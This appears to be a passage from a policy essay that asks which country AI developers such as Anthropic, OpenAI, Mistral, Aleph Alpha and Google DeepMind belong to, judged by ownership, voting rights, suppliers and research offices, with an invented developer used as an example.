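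A data centre is a different kind of foreign investment. Larkfield's Norwegian site may pay local taxes and employ builders for a year or two, but people elsewhere design the models that run on it. In Tyson's terms, the site is more like Ricoh's assembly plant than Honda's operations, even if it costs far more to build.

AI weakens Reich's fourth step, that a skilled population will attract good employers, in a way that neither he nor Tyson considered. His examples of the lucrative work that Americans sold to foreign companies were legal, financial, research, engineering, advertising and consulting services. AI developers sell models that can do parts of all these jobs. A foreign company that once hired American lawyers might instead buy access to a model, which can run in any country with enough chips. Training people would still be worthwhile, since someone has to use the models well and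 catch their errors, but a government could no longer assume that employers must go where the skilled people are.

The step also assumes that people mostly stay in their own country. Most workers still do, but leading AI researchers can often choose among employers in several countries, so a government that pays to train them may find that they go on to work abroad.

### Benefits to users

The largest benefits of an AI company may go to people who neither work for it nor own any of it. Suppose a Portuguese engineering firm uses Larkfield's model to design bridges faster. Its engineers now add more value to the world economy, which is what Reich wanted for Americans, even though Larkfield has no office in Portugal. The benefit can go further with open-weight models. Taiwan's government built its TAIDE chatbot on a Meta model without needing a Meta laboratory or shares in the company.

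Cars and copiers also helped their buyers, and Tyson mentioned lower prices and better products among the gains from successful companies. But each additional car takes more parts and labour, whereas a developer can train a model once and offer it to customers in a hundred countries, though serving them takes compute. A popular AI developer therefore benefits users nearly everywhere, so we cannot determine its nationality from where people use its models.

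The losses also cross borders. If a translator in Lisbon loses work to Larkfield's model, the Portuguese government cannot tax the founder's shares to pay for retraining. It may gain tax revenue from the engineering firm, but whether Portugal comes out ahead depends on how many of its people gain and how many lose, which a count of Larkfield's Portuguese customers would not show.

Tyson's memory-chip example shows the risk for countries that benefit only as users. Computer makers gained a great deal from Japanese chips until supplies ran short and their suppliers turned out to be competitors as well. An AI developer can likewise sell a model to software companies while making software that competes with theirs. Tyson was concerned about dependence on a few suppliers, so a country might do better with access to several foreign developers than with one mediocre developer of its own. Open-weight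 models also reduce dependence, because a firm in Lisbon that has downloaded one can keep running it even if the developer later raises its prices or stops serving Portugal.

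## Nationality by ownership: Gulf and other foreign capital in AI companies

Under the ownership test, a company has the nationality of the people or government that own it. Larkfield, the invented developer, has an Emirati state fund among its shareholders. Foreign governments and companies also own parts of the real American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, the last of which Elon Musk founded and later merged into his rocket company, SpaceX. None of the foreign stakes described here is close to a majority, but some are worth tens of billions of dollars.

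### Foreign shareholders in American developers

MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi, has backed all three. The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala and the AI conglomerate G42 founded it in 2024, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates.

MGX co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic in February 2026 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi's $100 Billion AI Bet*, 2026), at a valuation of $380 billion. Varghese (2026), in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*, reports that MGX then joined a $65 billion round at a valuation of $965 billion. MGX bought more shares in Anthropic's initial public offering before trading began on 19 November. It also co-led a $122 billion round for OpenAI and took part in a $20 billion round for xAI.

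Those figures are for whole rounds, and MGX supplied only part of each. For Anthropic, though, we can calculate a minimum stake. An MGX spokesperson put the firm's paper gain at about $20 billion when the shares closed at $97.17 on their first day. A holding must be worth at least as much as the gain on it, so MGX had at least 206 million shares. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the company, which implies about 13.3 billion shares in total. MGX therefore owned at least 1.5% of Anthropic, and somewhat more because the value of its holding also included what it had paid for the shares.

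Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, as a "significant" investor in its $13 billion round in September 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025). The QIA invested again in Anthropic's $65 billion round, according to Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*. It had also invested in xAI in December 2024, alongside Oman's state fund and the Saudi company Kingdom Holding.

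*The Gulf states are betting big on AI* (Hancock, 2026) describes a larger Saudi investment. HUMAIN, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, put $3 billion into xAI's $20 billion round in February 2026 and described itself as a "significant" minority shareholder. xAI merged with SpaceX soon afterwards, and HUMAIN's stake became SpaceX shares. Investors expected SpaceX to be worth $1.77 trillion when it listed in June. Even if HUMAIN's stake had grown fivefold by then, to $15 billion, it would have been less than 1% of the combined company.

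The biggest foreign stake with a published percentage belongs to SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor. SoftBank has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI for about 13% of the company and valued that holding at $99.6 billion, according to Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* (2026). It paid the last $30 billion in three equal instalments, the final one on 1 October 2026, according to a Chinese business news report, 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026).

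Other foreign investors come from a wider range of places. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC is one of Anthropic's largest investors and will keep its shares after the IPO, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC bought shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the IPO. Damac, an Emirati property company, was an early investor, according to Rahman's *How Anthropic co-founders and investors are expected to make billions* (2026).

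American companies still have much larger stakes in Anthropic than MGX's known minimum. Google has 13.4% and Amazon has 14.6%, for a total of 28%. Amazon also holds notes, a form of debt that it can exchange for shares under certain conditions. If it exchanged them all, its stake would rise to 23.6%. A table of shareholders can thus understate what an investor stands to gain.

Less is public about OpenAI's owners, because OpenAI has not had to publish a prospectus, the detailed document a company issues when it offers shares to the public. It filed preliminary papers confidentially in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), and was still preparing for a possible listing in October.

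### What a stake buys

Besides votes and a share of the company's value, large investors often negotiate for the board seats, observers and vetoes that American investment reviewers look for. They may also want regular access to unpublished accounts, or a commercial deal such as a contract to supply chips or permission to resell the company's models. Because these rights come from contracts, two investors with the same number of shares may have very different power.

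Only the OpenAI Foundation, an American non-profit, appoints OpenAI's board, regardless of how much other investors own. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, gives Microsoft 27% and the foundation 26%, though both figures probably predate the $122 billion round, which would have reduced them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that a restructuring left the foundation in control of the commercial company. SoftBank would therefore have to persuade the foundation if it wanted different directors.

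Anthropic separates voting rights from investment more thoroughly. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Investors, including the public | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes, the same as Class A |
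| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, from a single share | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial interest in the company. Its job is to help ensure that the company weighs its public purpose as well as its profits, and it chooses some of the directors. The general vote covers most questions that go to shareholders, including the election of the other directors. Amazon and Google hold only Class N shares, so their 28% stake carries no general vote.

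Suppose a foreign state fund owns 5% of the Class A shares. The co-founders' single share takes 50.1% of the general vote, which leaves 49.9% for all the Class A shares together. The fund's part of the general vote is

5% × 49.9% = 2.495%, or about 2.5%.

The trust elects a majority of the board, and the fund has no vote on those directors. Even if every other Class A shareholder voted with the fund, the co-founders would still outvote them by 50.1% to 49.9%.

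The small vote that comes with 5% of Class A shares could cost up to about $40 billion at the IPO price of $83 a share. Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares make up 28% of Anthropic, so Class A shares are at most 72% of the company, and 5% of them is at most 3.6%.

Class N shares generally become Class A shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, so a foreign fund that bought Amazon's shares could gain votes that Amazon does not have. If the fund bought Amazon's entire holding for $161 billion, and Google's were then the only Class N shares left, the fund would own about 17% of the Class A shares but have only about 8% of the general vote.

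These rules keep control away from foreign investors and from nearly everyone else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus to mean that the founders can run the company indefinitely and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust, but that the trust will take over once enough founders leave. Investors on several continents share economic ownership of Anthropic, while voting control belongs to a few people at the American company and a trust it created.

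### Influence without votes

A company may try to please a rich investor even if the investor cannot outvote anyone. Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds, as Semafor notes, but later changed its mind. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the change in a memo to staff, parts of which WIRED published in July 2025. He wrote that staying at the frontier would be much harder without Middle Eastern capital, though he admitted that taking it would probably enrich dictators.

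Amodei wanted the Gulf states to be purely financial investors. He still opposed building large AI training data centres in the region, because he thought it dangerous to give authoritarian governments control over part of the AI supply chain. But he saw that taking their money could weaken this position, because an investor that may contribute to the next funding round has what he called "soft power" over the company, which makes its other requests harder to refuse. He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and to refuse any that came.

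Gulf governments can offer AI companies energy and land for data centres as well as money. G42, one of MGX's founders, is building a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI. An executive who depends on the same group of Emirati institutions for both funding and computing power might hesitate to criticise Emirati policy, even without being asked to keep quiet.

Investors can have considerable leverage without votes, as the American cloud companies do over Anthropic. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Anthropic has also promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over several years, whether or not it uses the capacity. It warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own computing needs,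 or those of its competitors, ahead of Anthropic's.

However, most of this leverage comes from supplying chips and customers, so Google and Amazon would keep it even if they sold all their shares. A Gulf fund that only owns shares is in a much weaker position. A Gulf government that also provides data centres and electricity would be in a position closer to Google's.

One reply to the worry is that passive minority investors do not change what companies do. MGX's choice of companies fits this view. According to Semafor's summary of a Bloomberg profile, MGX's investment chief sees OpenAI as the leader with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics. Financing all three makes sense for an investor that wants to make money from AI and is unsure which company will win, whereas one that wanted to direct a single developer's work would have little reason to finance two of its rivals.

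Investors can also depend on the AI companies they fund. SoftBank has raised a $10 billion loan whose safeguards are tied to its OpenAI shares, and it has committed billions more to data centres that it expects OpenAI to use. If OpenAI did badly, SoftBank could lose money on the shares and the data centres and have trouble with its lenders. That gives SoftBank strong reasons to take an interest in how OpenAI is run, but makes it hard for SoftBank to threaten to withdraw.

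Anthropic needs new investment less than it did when Amodei wrote the memo. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that before the IPO the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. An investor's threat to stay out of the next funding round would have had little force. But he also puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, and thinks it will need more. It could pay for much of that from revenue if sales keep growing. If they don't, it may have to go back to the few investors who can provide such large sums, several of which are in the Gulf.

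Neither side of this argument has much direct evidence. The best evidence for the worry is that the prospect of Gulf money led Anthropic to drop a principle before the Qatari fund had become a shareholder. But that principle was about whose money to accept. Changing a model, a safety rule or a position on export controls to suit an investor would go further. Anthropic's share classes support the reply, but they are evidence only of what investors can force the company to do, not of what executives might do voluntarily to keep an investor happy.

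A better test would be a case in which a developer and its Gulf investors wanted different things, such as limits on chip exports to the Gulf. The Gulf states want the chips, and Amodei opposed large training centres there. If Anthropic argued for such limits less often after taking the money, the worry would look more serious, although a change in government policy or commercial plans could also explain the shift. If it kept arguing for them and the investors stayed, the reply would look stronger.

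### Whose money is it?

Calling MGX's stake "Emirati" oversimplifies where the money comes from. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI* that MGX closed a $49 billion fund in July 2026 with investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. Most Gulf sovereign wealth funds mainly invest their own state's money, but MGX set out to attract outside institutions as well.

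If such a fund holds $10 billion of shares in an American developer, and American pension funds supplied 15% of the fund's capital, then $1.5 billion of the "Emirati" stake belongs economically to American pensioners, leaving fees aside. If Emirati institutions supplied 60%, their part is $6 billion, and the remaining $2.5 billion belongs to investors elsewhere.

The manager of an investment fund, rather than its investors, usually decides how to vote the fund's shares. Executives of Mubadala and G42 sit on MGX's board. An American pension fund that invested through MGX would share in the profits from the developer, but would probably have no say in how MGX voted. The stake could therefore be partly American by economic ownership but entirely under Emirati control.

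Tracing a foreign investor's own shareholders can lead back to the AI company's home country. Microsoft, a large shareholder in OpenAI, has also held a minority stake in G42 since 2024. Through G42 it may have an indirect interest in MGX, which owns shares in OpenAI. Whether any such indirect holding in OpenAI counts as Emirati or American depends on how many layers of ownership one traces.

SoftBank's stake in OpenAI has a similar history. The Saudi sovereign wealth fund and Mubadala both invested heavily in SoftBank's first Vision Fund, which had $93 billion for technology companies. However, SoftBank invested its latest $30 billion in OpenAI through a second fund, and raised the last $10 billion of it by selling foreign-currency bonds. The bond buyers financed a Japanese stake in an American company, but they receive interest rather than a share of OpenAI's profits.

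Even the stakes held by American companies are partly foreign-owned, because foreign governments buy shares in Amazon and in Alphabet, Google's parent. The two companies together own 28% of Anthropic, so a sovereign wealth fund with 1% of each would indirectly own 0.28% of Anthropic. That stake was worth about $3 billion at the IPO price, as much as HUMAIN invested in xAI, and the fund might never have made a decision about Anthropic.

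A shareholder register will therefore not show exactly how much of an AI company belongs to each country. The legal tests avoid this problem because they depend only on control or majority ownership, which are usually easier to establish than the nationality of all the capital.

### Investors on both sides

Foreign capital in American developers does not by itself contradict the two-team picture, since an ally can finance a team without changing which side the team is on. That picture would be harder to defend if the same investors also owned parts of Chinese developers.

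Some Gulf state-owned investors have put money into Chinese AI developers. In May 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that Prosperity7, a venture capital fund owned by the Saudi state oil company Aramco, had joined a funding round of about $400 million for Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models. MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, was one of its cornerstone investors, which commit to buying shares before a listing and usually must hold them for six months. Sheikh Tahnoon, the chairman of MGX, another Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, has also chaired the authority since 2023.

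So Saudi state institutions have financed both xAI and Zhipu, and those of Abu Dhabi have financed both MiniMax and three of its American competitors. If MiniMax takes customers from OpenAI, Abu Dhabi may lose on one investment and gain on another. Its financial interest is more in the success of AI companies generally than in the success of one country's companies over another's.

The investments in Chinese companies are much smaller than those in American ones, however. OpenAI's $122 billion round was about three hundred times as large as the whole Zhipu round that Prosperity7 joined. A state that puts a few hundred million dollars into Chinese companies and many billions into American ones is not neutral, even if it would be glad to profit from both. The purchases date from 2024 and January 2026, and either investor may have sold since.

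ByteDance, which develops large AI models and runs TikTok, is the strongest Chinese example of foreign private ownership. Global institutions own most of its shares, and some of them are American, so a rise in its value makes many Americans richer. Since January 2025, US Treasury rules have prohibited some new American investments in Chinese AI developers and required investors to report others.

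Companies with shareholders in common can still be rivals. Many pension funds own shares in both Boeing and Airbus, yet the two companies compete for orders, and governments on both sides of the Atlantic treat them as national assets. But shared ownership does mean that when an American or Chinese AI developer succeeds, investors in other countries gain too.

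## European AI companies financed by American capital

In June 2026 the US government paused foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, and European governments became more anxious to have AI developers of their own. Landauro and Howcroft report in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* that many people see Mistral, a three-year-old company in Paris, as Europe's best chance of a leading AI developer. But American investors led its first three funding rounds, which raises the question of how European it is.

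### What a "sovereign" AI company promises

Sovereign AI is AI that a state claims to control or be able to rely on without foreign permission. Chavez defines it as a government policy of putting models, infrastructure and data in the hands of domestic actors. In *Sovereign AI in 2025*, Dale (2025) defines it more strictly, ruling out any dependence on foreign platforms or companies. He thinks only China arguably meets this definition. Even the United States has no company that makes complete lithography machines, which print the circuits on advanced chips, though its influence over foreign suppliers gives it much the same freedom in practice.

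In Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, sovereignty means the customer's control over its data, its models, its computing power and the systems it runs. This definition does not depend on the nationality of the supplier's shareholders. A French bank could get much of this control by running an American open-weight model on its own servers. In August, Mistral (2026) announced a partnership with HUMAIN to advance sovereign AI in Saudi Arabia, where Mistral is a foreign supplier.

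A company that calls itself a European sovereign AI company may be claiming any of five things:

- It is registered in Europe, and its managers run it from there.
- Europeans own most of it.
- Its models run in European data centres.
- It does not depend on foreign chips or clouds.
- No foreign government can give it orders.

### Mistral's investors

Start-ups sell shares in successive rounds, starting with a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. BusinessGhana's *What is Mistral AI* covers Mistral's first two rounds, and Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) covers the fourth.

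| Round | Amount | Valuation | Led by | Home of lead investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, June 2023 | $112 million | $260 million | Lightspeed | United States |
| Series A, December 2023 | €385 million | $2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz | United States |
| Series B, June 2024 | €600 million, including debt | About €5.8 billion | General Catalyst | United States |
| Series C, September 2025 | €1.7 billion | €11.7 billion | ASML | Netherlands |
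| Series D, September 2026 | €3 billion | More than €21 billion | Samsung, with the Scaleup Europe Fund and PSG Equity | South Korea, EU, United States |

European investors took part from the beginning. The seed investors included Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, and the French telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, as well as Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The French bank BNP Paribas and the shipping company CMA CGM joined the next round.

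ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, has the only stake in Mistral with a published percentage. Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, an entry in an anonymous directory, lists it as 11% after Series C. At that round's valuation, 11% was worth about €1.3 billion, so ASML supplied roughly three quarters of the money raised. If ASML had bought no shares in Series D, its stake would have fallen to about 9.4%, but it took part in that round too.

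The Series D investors together bought at most about 14% of Mistral (€3 billion of €21 billion). Mistral names 23 of them, and at least nine have American headquarters, including BlackRock, Nvidia and all three firms that led the early rounds. The list does not show how much each investor owns, and Mistral has not published a breakdown by country. According to the directory, the founders, Bpifrance and other European investors provide a "European-majority hedge", but it gives no supporting figures.

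European public investors are now prominent among Mistral's shareholders. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral*, points out that the European Commission is itself an investor in the Scaleup Europe Fund, and the state of Luxembourg bought shares. He thinks this public investment supports Mistral's story about sovereignty but also makes the company politically dependent.

Mistral is still small compared with its American competitors. In September, Anthropic's valuation was about 40 times as high. Mistral had more than 125 business customers and expected to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year, with growth particularly in Asia and North America.

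### American chips in French data centres

Mistral, which has many American shareholders, runs some of its own data centres. Seven banks lent it money for 13,800 American-designed Nvidia processors at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. Five of the banks are French, and the other two are HSBC and Japan's MUFG. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres* (2026) puts the loan at $830 million.

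That site brought Mistral's capacity to 44 megawatts. The company wants 200 by the end of 2027 and 1,000 by 2030, and will presumably need Nvidia for much of that expansion. Mistral also rents space for a 10-megawatt cluster in Paris from the American company Digital Realty, according to Alsop (2026) in *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*.

Microsoft already owned some Mistral shares when it agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European computing capacity. The deal gave it no new stake (Dastin, *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*). In return, Microsoft distributes more of Mistral's models through its cloud services. Customers can also use Microsoft's software to run Mistral's open models in their own data centres, and in a joint statement, the companies promise options that work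 when "fully disconnected" (AAP, *Microsoft and Mistral expand strategic partnership*).

### The case against the sovereignty claim

Critics can argue that American money makes this sovereignty meaningless. Europeans want a supplier of their own mainly in case of a serious dispute with Washington. In such a dispute, American shareholders would have to obey American law and would have other investments at home to protect. If they have enough influence over Mistral, the company would be least reliable when Europe needs it. Dale makes a similar point about European data centres, saying that sovereignty suffers if a foreign investor controls key decisions.

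Some critics think the problem is much wider than shareholdings. According to a summary by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari argue that Europe's AI market is deeply entangled with the dominant American companies, in ways that more European supply and demand alone cannot undo. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) compares European start-ups to tenants whose landlords are increasingly their competitors.

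Governments usually attach conditions to the money they give companies. Saari sees an "inversion of conditionality" in the EU's AI policy, and a commentary in Tech Policy Press uses the phrase when discussing private investors who set conditions for governments.

The commentary's example is a pledge that investors made in Paris, which depended on Europe "streamlining and simplifying" its laws. In February 2025 the EU had announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €150 billion from private companies, some from outside the EU. If investors can change the law for everyone in this way, the number of votes they have in any one start-up matters less. But European investors can also ask for deregulation, so the example shows the power of private capital more clearly than the power of Americans.

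The American share of the money is hard to determine because investment funds often raise money in several countries, as MGX does. The AI Now Institute, in its dataset of European AI start-ups, assigns each investor to the country of its main headquarters.

Venture funds create another risk because they have to sell their shares eventually, and the highest bidder may be American. DeepMind was a British company until Google bought it. After reports that Apple was considering buying Mistral, then worth about €5.8 billion, a member of France's Assemblée nationale asked the government what it would do about this threat to French and European digital sovereignty. France can block foreign takeovers in sensitive technologies, including AI, so a sale would need the government's consent as well as the shareholders', though this protects Mistral only as long as ministers are willing to use the power.

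### Cutting off a customer

Suppose that Washington wants Mistral to stop serving a Danish government agency, and Mistral's managers want to keep the contract.

An American fund with a few percent of Mistral's shares could object to the contract or sell its shares. It could not cancel the contract unless it had negotiated an unusual right to do so. It also could not take back the money it had paid for newly issued shares, or take the models, which belong to Mistral. This is a strong reply to the critics, because even a large group of minority investors owns shares in the company, not the technology.

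The claim that the founders keep control is less certain. If each valuation in the table includes the new money, and all of that money bought new shares, investors bought about 43%, 21%, 10%, 15% and 14% of the company in the five rounds. The part left for the founders and staff is then

0.57 × 0.79 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.86 ≈ 0.30, or about 30%.

This rough estimate ignores any shares the founders have sold and counts the Series B debt as shares. It still suggests that investors own most of Mistral, so if every share carried one vote, the founders could not win a contested vote with their shares alone. But Mistral is a *société par actions simplifiée*, a French type of company whose shareholders have wide freedom to decide who holds which powers. The founders may therefore have more control than a 30% stake would normally give them, or investors may have vetoes.

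Mistral's defenders can also point to the scarcity of European growth capital. Sifted, a news site about European start-ups, describes the €5 billion Scaleup Europe Fund as a response to this problem. Mistral's last round alone would have used up 60% of the fund. Scarcity explains why a company took American money, but it doesn't affect what the investors could do in a crisis. The explanation also doesn't fit Mistral's history very well. If late-stage money is the main shortage, Americans should have led the later rounds, but they led the first three, and a Dutch and a Korean manufacturer led the next two. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, thinks it significant that Mistral's recent backing has come from industry and not from American venture capital.

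The US government could probably influence Mistral more through its suppliers and customers than through its shareholders. If it restricted exports of Nvidia chips to Mistral, the company could keep using its processors near Paris but could not expand as planned. It could also press Microsoft, which has promised to spend billions with Mistral, to spend less. Mistral hopes to reach $1 billion in annual revenue, so it would find it hard to offend a customer of that size, whether or not that customer owned shares.

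ASML's history shows how effective such pressure can be. The Dutch company is the only maker of the machines needed for the most advanced chips, but it relies on American technology for important parts of them. The US government owns none of ASML, yet under American pressure, Dale notes, the company is forbidden to sell those machines to China.

The risk to the Danish agency depends on how it uses Mistral's models. If it reaches them through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft could cut it off even if Mistral objected. If it uses Mistral's data centre near Paris, Washington would have to persuade Mistral or the French government to cut it off. If it runs a downloaded open-weight model on its own servers, neither Washington nor Mistral could easily stop it, although it might get no more updates. That option covers only some of Mistral's products, because the company also sells proprietary services,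 according to InforCapital's company profile *Mistral AI*.

Mistral can support its claims to European management and data centres, but not to independence from American chips. Majority European ownership is unproven. Freedom from foreign orders is the hardest to judge, because the American government can pressure Mistral to comply even where it has no authority over the company, and American law applies to some of the companies that host and distribute Mistral's models. Still, the pause on Anthropic's models in June required only a decision in Washington, whereas pausing models that Mistral serves from France would require someone in Paris to cooperate.

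### Aleph Alpha and AMI Labs

Aleph Alpha, from Heidelberg, was for a time Germany's main hope for a developer of large language models. It raised most of its money from German investors, including Schwarz Group, the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl. The German government supported its 2023 funding round, as the French government supported Mistral's. Although Aleph Alpha relied less on American capital than Mistral did, it struggled against larger competitors and turned to software that helps organisations use AI. This suggests that American capital is not the main threat to a European AI company.

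On 16 September 2026, Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement with the Canadian developer Cohere, subject to regulatory approval (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*). The combined company will keep Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). Aleph Alpha still belongs to its existing shareholders until the deal closes, when it will join a group whose investors include the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD.

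Aleph Alpha still presents itself as German. In the autumn it released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, and dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported the release under a headline that translates as "Sovereign AI made in Germany". That claim holds for its management and staff in Heidelberg. After the merger, it will have a stronger claim to being non-American than to being European, and a German ministry may care more that it is not American.

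If the US government wanted the merged company to drop the Danish agency, it could pressure managers in Toronto as well as Berlin. Cohere (2026) has promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty". These would help the agency only if they let the German business keep serving it even if managers in Toronto objected, for instance by giving that business its own copy of the models and the right to run them.

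Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, started AMI Labs to build models that learn how the physical world works, for use in areas such as robotics. Its headquarters and research leadership are in Paris, and it has offices in New York, Montreal and Singapore. Its founders share ownership with the investors in its $1.03 billion seed round, who include Jeff Bezos, Eric Schmidt, Nvidia and Samsung.

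AMI may need years to produce anything it can sell, so it has no important customers that Washington could cut off. The long wait could also give its investors more influence than Mistral's have, because AMI will probably need more money before it has revenue or a large government-backed shareholder, and Mistral already has both. AMI's best protection is that its investors are paying for the work of particular researchers, who could leave if they disliked the investors' demands. So far, AMI can claim to be European mainly because those researchers' leaders are in Paris.

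## Research offices and staff in several countries

The largest AI developers are harder to assign to one country by their research than AMI Labs is, because most of them do research in more than one country and hire researchers from many more. Where a company does its research is separate from where its researchers come from, so Larkfield's London office would still be doing research in Britain if every engineer there were Indian.

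### Laboratories and sales offices

A list of a developer's foreign offices can make its research look more international than it is. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that Milan would be its sixth European office, after London, Dublin, Paris, Zurich and Munich. The Milan team will mostly help Italian companies and software developers use its models. Anthropic describes the Zurich office, led by the AI scientist Neil Houlsby, as small and focused on research. The London office does both kinds of work. Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026) puts its staff there at more than 200, including about 60 AI safety researchers, and the company has taken space for around 800. It also has offices in Tokyo, Seoul and Bengaluru, according to Anthropic (2025).

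OpenAI has its European headquarters in Dublin but plans to make London its largest research centre outside San Francisco. In February 2026 it had around 30 researchers in London working on its coding assistant Codex and its GPT-5.2 model, according to Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026). Its chief research officer promised that London staff would "own key components" of its most advanced research (City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*). RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* puts its total London staff at about 200, including sales and customer support, so about one in seven was a researcher. OpenAI's new London office will have room for 544 people.

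Even an office called a "lab" may not develop new models. Ang (2026) reports in *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both opened "applied AI labs" there. OpenAI's will be a base for engineers who work inside customers' organisations and adapt its products for them, which is skilled work but closer to installing a model than to developing one.

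Chinese companies are hiring in Singapore too. Ang finds that Chinese technology giants there offer people with doctorates in AI between $150,000 and $273,000 a year, and names Tencent and Alibaba among the companies that use the city to expand abroad. An executive at Bright Data, an Israeli company with many Chinese customers, told her that researchers at some of those customers cannot leave China without informing the government. China has barred the founders of one start-up, Manus, from leaving. Companies can avoid these restrictions by hiring local employees at an office abroad. Such an office does not necessarily do much model development, though, and a company may want it mainly to reach foreign customers.

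Meta opened an AI laboratory in Paris in 2015. Two of its researchers, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, later left to help found Mistral.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind is by far the largest of these foreign research operations. City AM puts its British staff at around 2,000, which would be about a third of the 6,000 total that Wikipedia's *Google DeepMind* gives for 2025. The Wikipedia article also calls the laboratory "British-American".

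Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for about $500 million. According to *House · Google DeepMind*, a history on a personal website, the sale required that DeepMind remain independent in London and that Google set up an independent board to oversee the ethics of how people used its technology. In 2023 Google combined DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, which gave the London managers a much larger role in Google's products.

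DeepMind still has a British company, which provides research and development services to the other companies in its group, according to its accounts for 2024 (DeepMind, 2025). Its revenue of £1.33 billion that year came from those companies. Its researchers formally work for other parts of Alphabet, Google's American parent, according to a summary by FutureSearch, and the group charged DeepMind £1.01 billion for staff in 2024.

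Google nevertheless controlled its main AI models from London for a time. Hassabis demanded and got more power after an embarrassing failure of Google's image generator in 2024, according to The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California*. Then Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, taking oversight of the Gemini models with him.

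Google made the change formal in August 2026. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Google chief executive Sundar Pichai and Hassabis told employees that Hassabis would give up daily management and become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, while staying in London. Kavukcuoglu now runs Gemini development and frontier research and reports to Pichai, and DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive.

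In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers described this as a shift of power to California. A Google spokesperson disputed that, saying much of the leadership would stay in London and DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. The two accounts are partly compatible, since most managers can stay in London while the most important decisions move elsewhere. The *Hertz* test looks for the place where senior officers direct a business. A judge applying it to DeepMind in 2025 might reasonably have chosen London, but Mountain View now looks more likely. Gemini's training runs take place in data centres that may be far from both cities, but the person in charge of the runs works in California.

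Britain has less power over DeepMind than one might expect from its 2,000 jobs there. Nolan reports that in April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon run Gemini on its classified networks for any lawful purpose. Over 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. In May some London staff began campaigning for a union. Google refused to recognise it voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service.

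If the talks fail, British law allows a union with enough support to apply for compulsory recognition. But recognition would oblige Google to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, not over the Pentagon contract that led the staff to organise.

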